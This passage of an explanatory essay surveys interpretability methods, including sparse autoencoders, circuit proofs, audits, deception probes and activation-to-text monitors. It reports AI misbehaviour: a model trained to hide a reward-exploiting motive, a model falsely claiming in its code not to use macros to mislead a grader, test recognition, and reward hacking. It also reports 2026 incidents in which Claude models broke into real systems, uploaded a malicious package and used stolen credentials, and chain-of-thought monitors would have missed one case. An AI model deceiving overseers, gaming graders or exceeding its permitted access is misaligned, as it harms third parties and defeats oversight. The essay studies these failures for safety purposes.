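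SAEs did help the team notice that only the harmless examples in an early version of the data contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks instead of intent. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs spotted misleading patterns of this kind about as well.

The probe's success explains little of the network, because the probe tests for only one piece of information. It also doesn't show that the model uses that information, just as finding traces of the hospital in the X-rays doesn't show that the model uses them.

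### Tracing a circuit through a language model

An SAE describes the features that one layer represents but not how they produce the features in the next. A related network, the transcoder, takes the input to one of the model's calculation steps and is trained to reproduce that step's output using a small number of active features. Researchers can then trace how features in one layer strengthen or weaken those in later layers.

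Anthropic used this approach, called circuit tracing, in 2025. In Amodei's example, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and the figure does not mean that they had explained a quarter of the model. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which people had found a small number by hand.

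The circuits also belong partly to the replacement network and not to the original model. Researchers can correct the differences for a given prompt, but the correction has no explanation of its own. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large the differences can become. For a set of activations around those produced by a sentence, they looked for the smallest δ such that

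|hᵢ − ĥᵢ| ≤ δ

for every activation i and every point in the set. For transcoders, they compared the outputs of the original step and its replacement in the same way. They used software that proves an upper limit on δ, along with a search for bad cases that gives a lower limit.

In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, both limits rose in later layers, so weaknesses in the proof software do not fully explain the growing gap. Ladner and Althoff consider the later layers arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation. Even small rewordings of a sentence could change which features were most active, although the model sometimes responded differently too. Training an SAE to keep δ small reduced the proven limit by about 90% in one layer, and fewer features were active at a time. This improvement applies only to single layers, because the software cannot yet handle a whole language model.

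### Turning an explanation into a proof

Research on circuits has come closest to a guarantee for a whole model with very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

Each model has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four numbers. Gross and colleagues found that a number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 40 gets over 200,000 times the weight of 30. The head then copies the number with the greatest weight to the output.

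To turn this into a proof, they wrote programs that take a model's weights and calculate a number b, and proved that for any model of this design

accuracy ≥ b.

A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists and counts the correct answers, which requires no understanding of how the model works. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy.

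A shorter proof uses the fact that the head takes an average. If the model answers correctly with each smaller number separately, it also answers correctly with any mixture of them. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Understanding the head shortens the proof because one check can cover many inputs. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and shows that average accuracy is at least 95.3%.

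Even shorter proofs also use the way the weights grow with the size of the number. One needs only 2²¹ operations but proves only that accuracy is at least 70.2%. This minimum is lower, even though the models are just as accurate, because the explanation is only approximately true and a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations gave higher minimums. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses such proofs to grade explanations, linking an explanation's accuracy to a tighter bound and its simplicity to a shorter proof.

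Even the 95.3% guarantee allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the possible lists. It limits how often the model fails but does not show which inputs are safe. Ruling out a rare fault would require a much tighter bound or a proof about that particular fault.

### Why the proofs do not scale

Small unexplained errors add up quickly in a proof. Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, with only a small error in each. They could not explain why these errors did not build up when the matrices were multiplied together, so the proof had to allow for the worst combination. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

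Deeper networks make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a rule for the error limit ε after each layer:

ε_new = K × ε_old + e,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and e is the new error it adds. If K is 2 and e is 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, more than a thousand times the error added by one layer. The real errors might largely cancel, but a proof can count on this only if someone can show why. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation that people could understand. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which would give a weaker kind of guarantee.

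The 2026 paper addresses another obstacle, the need to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. It derives the proof from a crosscoder, a type of SAE that uses one list of features to reconstruct many layers. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful limits for individual layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from features interacting within the same neuron. When training penalized these interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

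Other researchers prove narrower claims about more practical networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits in image classifiers and prove that each circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full model's for every input in a small region. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for attention heads in GPT-2. Earlier research had described two of these heads as detecting repeated words. For one head, Zhang and colleagues could prove that tiny changes to the input would not alter which word received the most attention in any of 60 sentences with a repeated name. For the other, they could prove this for only one of the sentences. The changes were much smaller than replacing a word, so even the successful proofs cover very little of what a user might type.

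Proving that a network performs well also requires a precise definition of good performance. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, a program can check every answer. The 2019 call asked about systems whose intended behaviour nobody has formally specified, and even a complete map of their circuits would not provide that specification.

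## Audits and monitors: what looking inside has found, and how reliably

AI companies look inside their models without a complete account of how the models work. In an audit, investigators search a model for faults, usually before release. A monitor checks the model while it runs. Both can succeed with partial explanations, because one good lead is enough to find a fault. But finding no fault means little unless the tool would probably have found one that was there. Researchers can measure how likely a tool is to find a fault by planting one and checking whether the tool detects it.

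### A model with a hidden motive

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training worked. It began with documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour. Some were harmless, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and others were harmful, such as not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so, which gave it dozens of odd habits with the single motive of exploiting reward models.

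Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the motive by using SAEs, searching the training data and holding conversations designed to reveal it. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it.

The winning teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show how much looking inside helped. Later experiments suggest that the data mattered a great deal. AI agents playing the same game succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE mainly served as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. A company auditing its own model also has the training data, but a real fault may not come from any document a search could find.

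### From activations to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could read the motive from the activations alone. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives h, the activations of one layer at one point in a text, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations from it. Training minimizes the average of

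‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it produces several descriptions, and training reinforces those that lead to smaller errors. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations).

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

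This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two neural networks could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced the risk by starting both copies on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' plain meaning.

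A rhyming experiment tested whether that meaning affected the model's behaviour. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned rabbits before the model had begun the second line. The researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. However, completely replacing the activations with those rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, so the description captured some of the information the model used but not everything it needed.

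### Invented details and high costs

NLAs also produce false descriptions. One description of the activations from the rhyme included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another correctly identified a passage as about Korean historical records, but included a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

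Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no original to compare it with. The verbalizer is itself a large language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things the activations do not contain. They therefore use NLAs to generate hypotheses, which they test by other means.

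The computation NLAs require also limits where people can use them. The main stage of training an NLA for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every set of activations it describes, which makes it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes take far less computation to run, so they are much better suited to constant monitoring.

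### How often the auditor won

In the auditing game, an AI agent with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAEs in this comparison were not trained on the invented documents. They revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not what connected them. The NLA was not trained on the documents either, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained what that model had learned.

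This is a clear improvement, but it gives little help in ruling out a motive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has one, and the auditor finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one failed search, the chance that the model has such a motive is

(0.5 × 0.85) ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) ≈ 46%.

An AI auditor can repeat its search, but this helps less if the attempts tend to miss the same things. Twenty attempts would find the motive 96% of the time if they were independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA reading a layer just before the middle of the network detected the idea of exploiting reward models, while one reading a layer two thirds of the way through did not. They knew from earlier research which layer to try. An investigator facing an unknown fault would not know, and repeated searches of the wrong layer could all fail.

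### Audits before release

Anthropic has used these tools on models it was about to release. Developers usually describe such work in a system card, which reports a new model's abilities, tests and known problems. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE that researchers trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's behaviour. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

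NLAs also pointed to problems that the model's own words did not hint at. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts for repeated instructions. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it had not. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing like that.

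An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the answer began. Researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found some. This is stronger evidence than the macro case because the training data independently confirmed the explanation.

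The audits also help show how far behavioural tests can be trusted. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic found signs of such recognition on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions such as deleting important files. In the second test, the model never mentioned suspecting that it was being tested. Anthropic found the same signs in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

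To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each reply and asked a language model whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They could not directly check what the model had recognised, so they tested whether the score responded to changes that should affect recognition. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests tended to lower the score, and pushing the activations towards a direction associated with being tested raised it. The score therefore responds to what it is meant to measure, but 26% is not the true frequency of recognition. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed. A model may also recognise a well-known benchmark without behaving differently because of it.

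### Detecting deception in a million replies

Monitoring has to cover far more text than an audit, and most of that text is harmless. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest replies from an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies in these scenarios.

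How useful this is depends on how rare deception is. Suppose that 100 replies in a million are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest replies:

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged replies, fewer than one in 100, are deceptive. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. The probe could still be useful as a filter, since it is easier to run a slower and more expensive check on 10,000 replies than on a million. But that check would have to work, and the five deceptive replies that the probe missed would never reach it.

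The 95% may not hold in real use either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack the examples needed to test such detectors. A false statement counts as strategic deception only if the model represents the truth and aims to mislead, and the reply alone does not show whether it does. Researchers can instruct a model to lie or train it to, but nobody knows whether its activations then resemble those of a model that deceives for reasons of its own. A probe could score well on such examples by detecting the instruction to play a liar rather than deception.

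This objection is weaker when people can confirm the fault in other ways. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed probes to catch attempts at misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A person can often recognise these attempts by reading the conversation. The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating, and probes that detect the cheating in real time. Cheating often leaves traces in the finished work, so researchers can check many of the alarms.

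### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed confirmed faults in real models. Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems in six of the 141,006 cybersecurity test runs that Anthropic reviewed. It later found a seventh run, from January. The models' task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's setup error had left the connection open. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 1,410 harmless runs alongside the original six.

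The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first took these statements as a sign of what the model believed, but retracted that interpretation in its full assessment in September. The evidence came mainly from behavioural experiments. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, separate copies of Mythos 5 classified 79% of the individual pieces of evidence from the run as signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the run treated only 1% that way. When researchers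 edited the transcript to make the simulation less plausible, the model usually continued its attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Interpretability supported a conclusion that other methods had already made likely, as analyses of the model's activations "weakly suggested" that its statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than it.

Anthropic traced the incidents to biased reasoning, which favours whatever lets the task continue, and to recklessness in completing the task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that earlier system cards had described both tendencies. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs, and Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical.

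Those findings correctly indicated what kind of thing might go wrong, but not how severe it would be or what would trigger it. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this serious. Before the incidents, it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was a simulation with signs that it was real. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. A handful of trials would probably have exposed the fault, but nobody had thought to create the situation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs.

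Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Comparing this rate with six runs in 141,006 is not a fair way to compare models, but the difference shows how much a measured failure rate depends on the setting.

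Anthropic's new real-time monitors, which can block an action, did better in retrospective tests, where they reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because the model argued convincingly in its reasoning that everything was simulated. This is a good reason to read activations as well as text, though if a model believes its own false reasoning, its activations may reflect that belief too.

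### Full understanding or useful tools

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the long-term aim as a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He argued that better understanding would also help set bounds on a model's possible errors, which matters in finance and other fields where a few mistakes can do great harm.

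Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubts that any such scan will be reliable enough to rule out deception. He doubts the same of methods that study only behaviour, so he wants several imperfect layers of defence, including interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would work directly on safety problems, judging progress by results on tasks that researchers can test now.

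In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That model often recognised safety tests, so researchers suppressed the activations associated with this recognition and ran the tests again. In some cases, the model behaved worse. Researchers were able to answer a practical question this way without mapping the network.

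Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose team built the sparse models with readable circuits, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that researchers are finding simpler circuits and testing more rigorously whether they are faithful, and that real understanding is more likely than a collection of useful tricks to keep working in new situations. The incidents give this argument some weight, since Anthropic could not tell from a list of known tendencies where they would become dangerous. But the readable circuits still come from small models, and companies must decide now whether to release large ones.

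Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because it needed to investigate incidents like those of the summer, and partly because written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

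Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, but turning activations into text was going better. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
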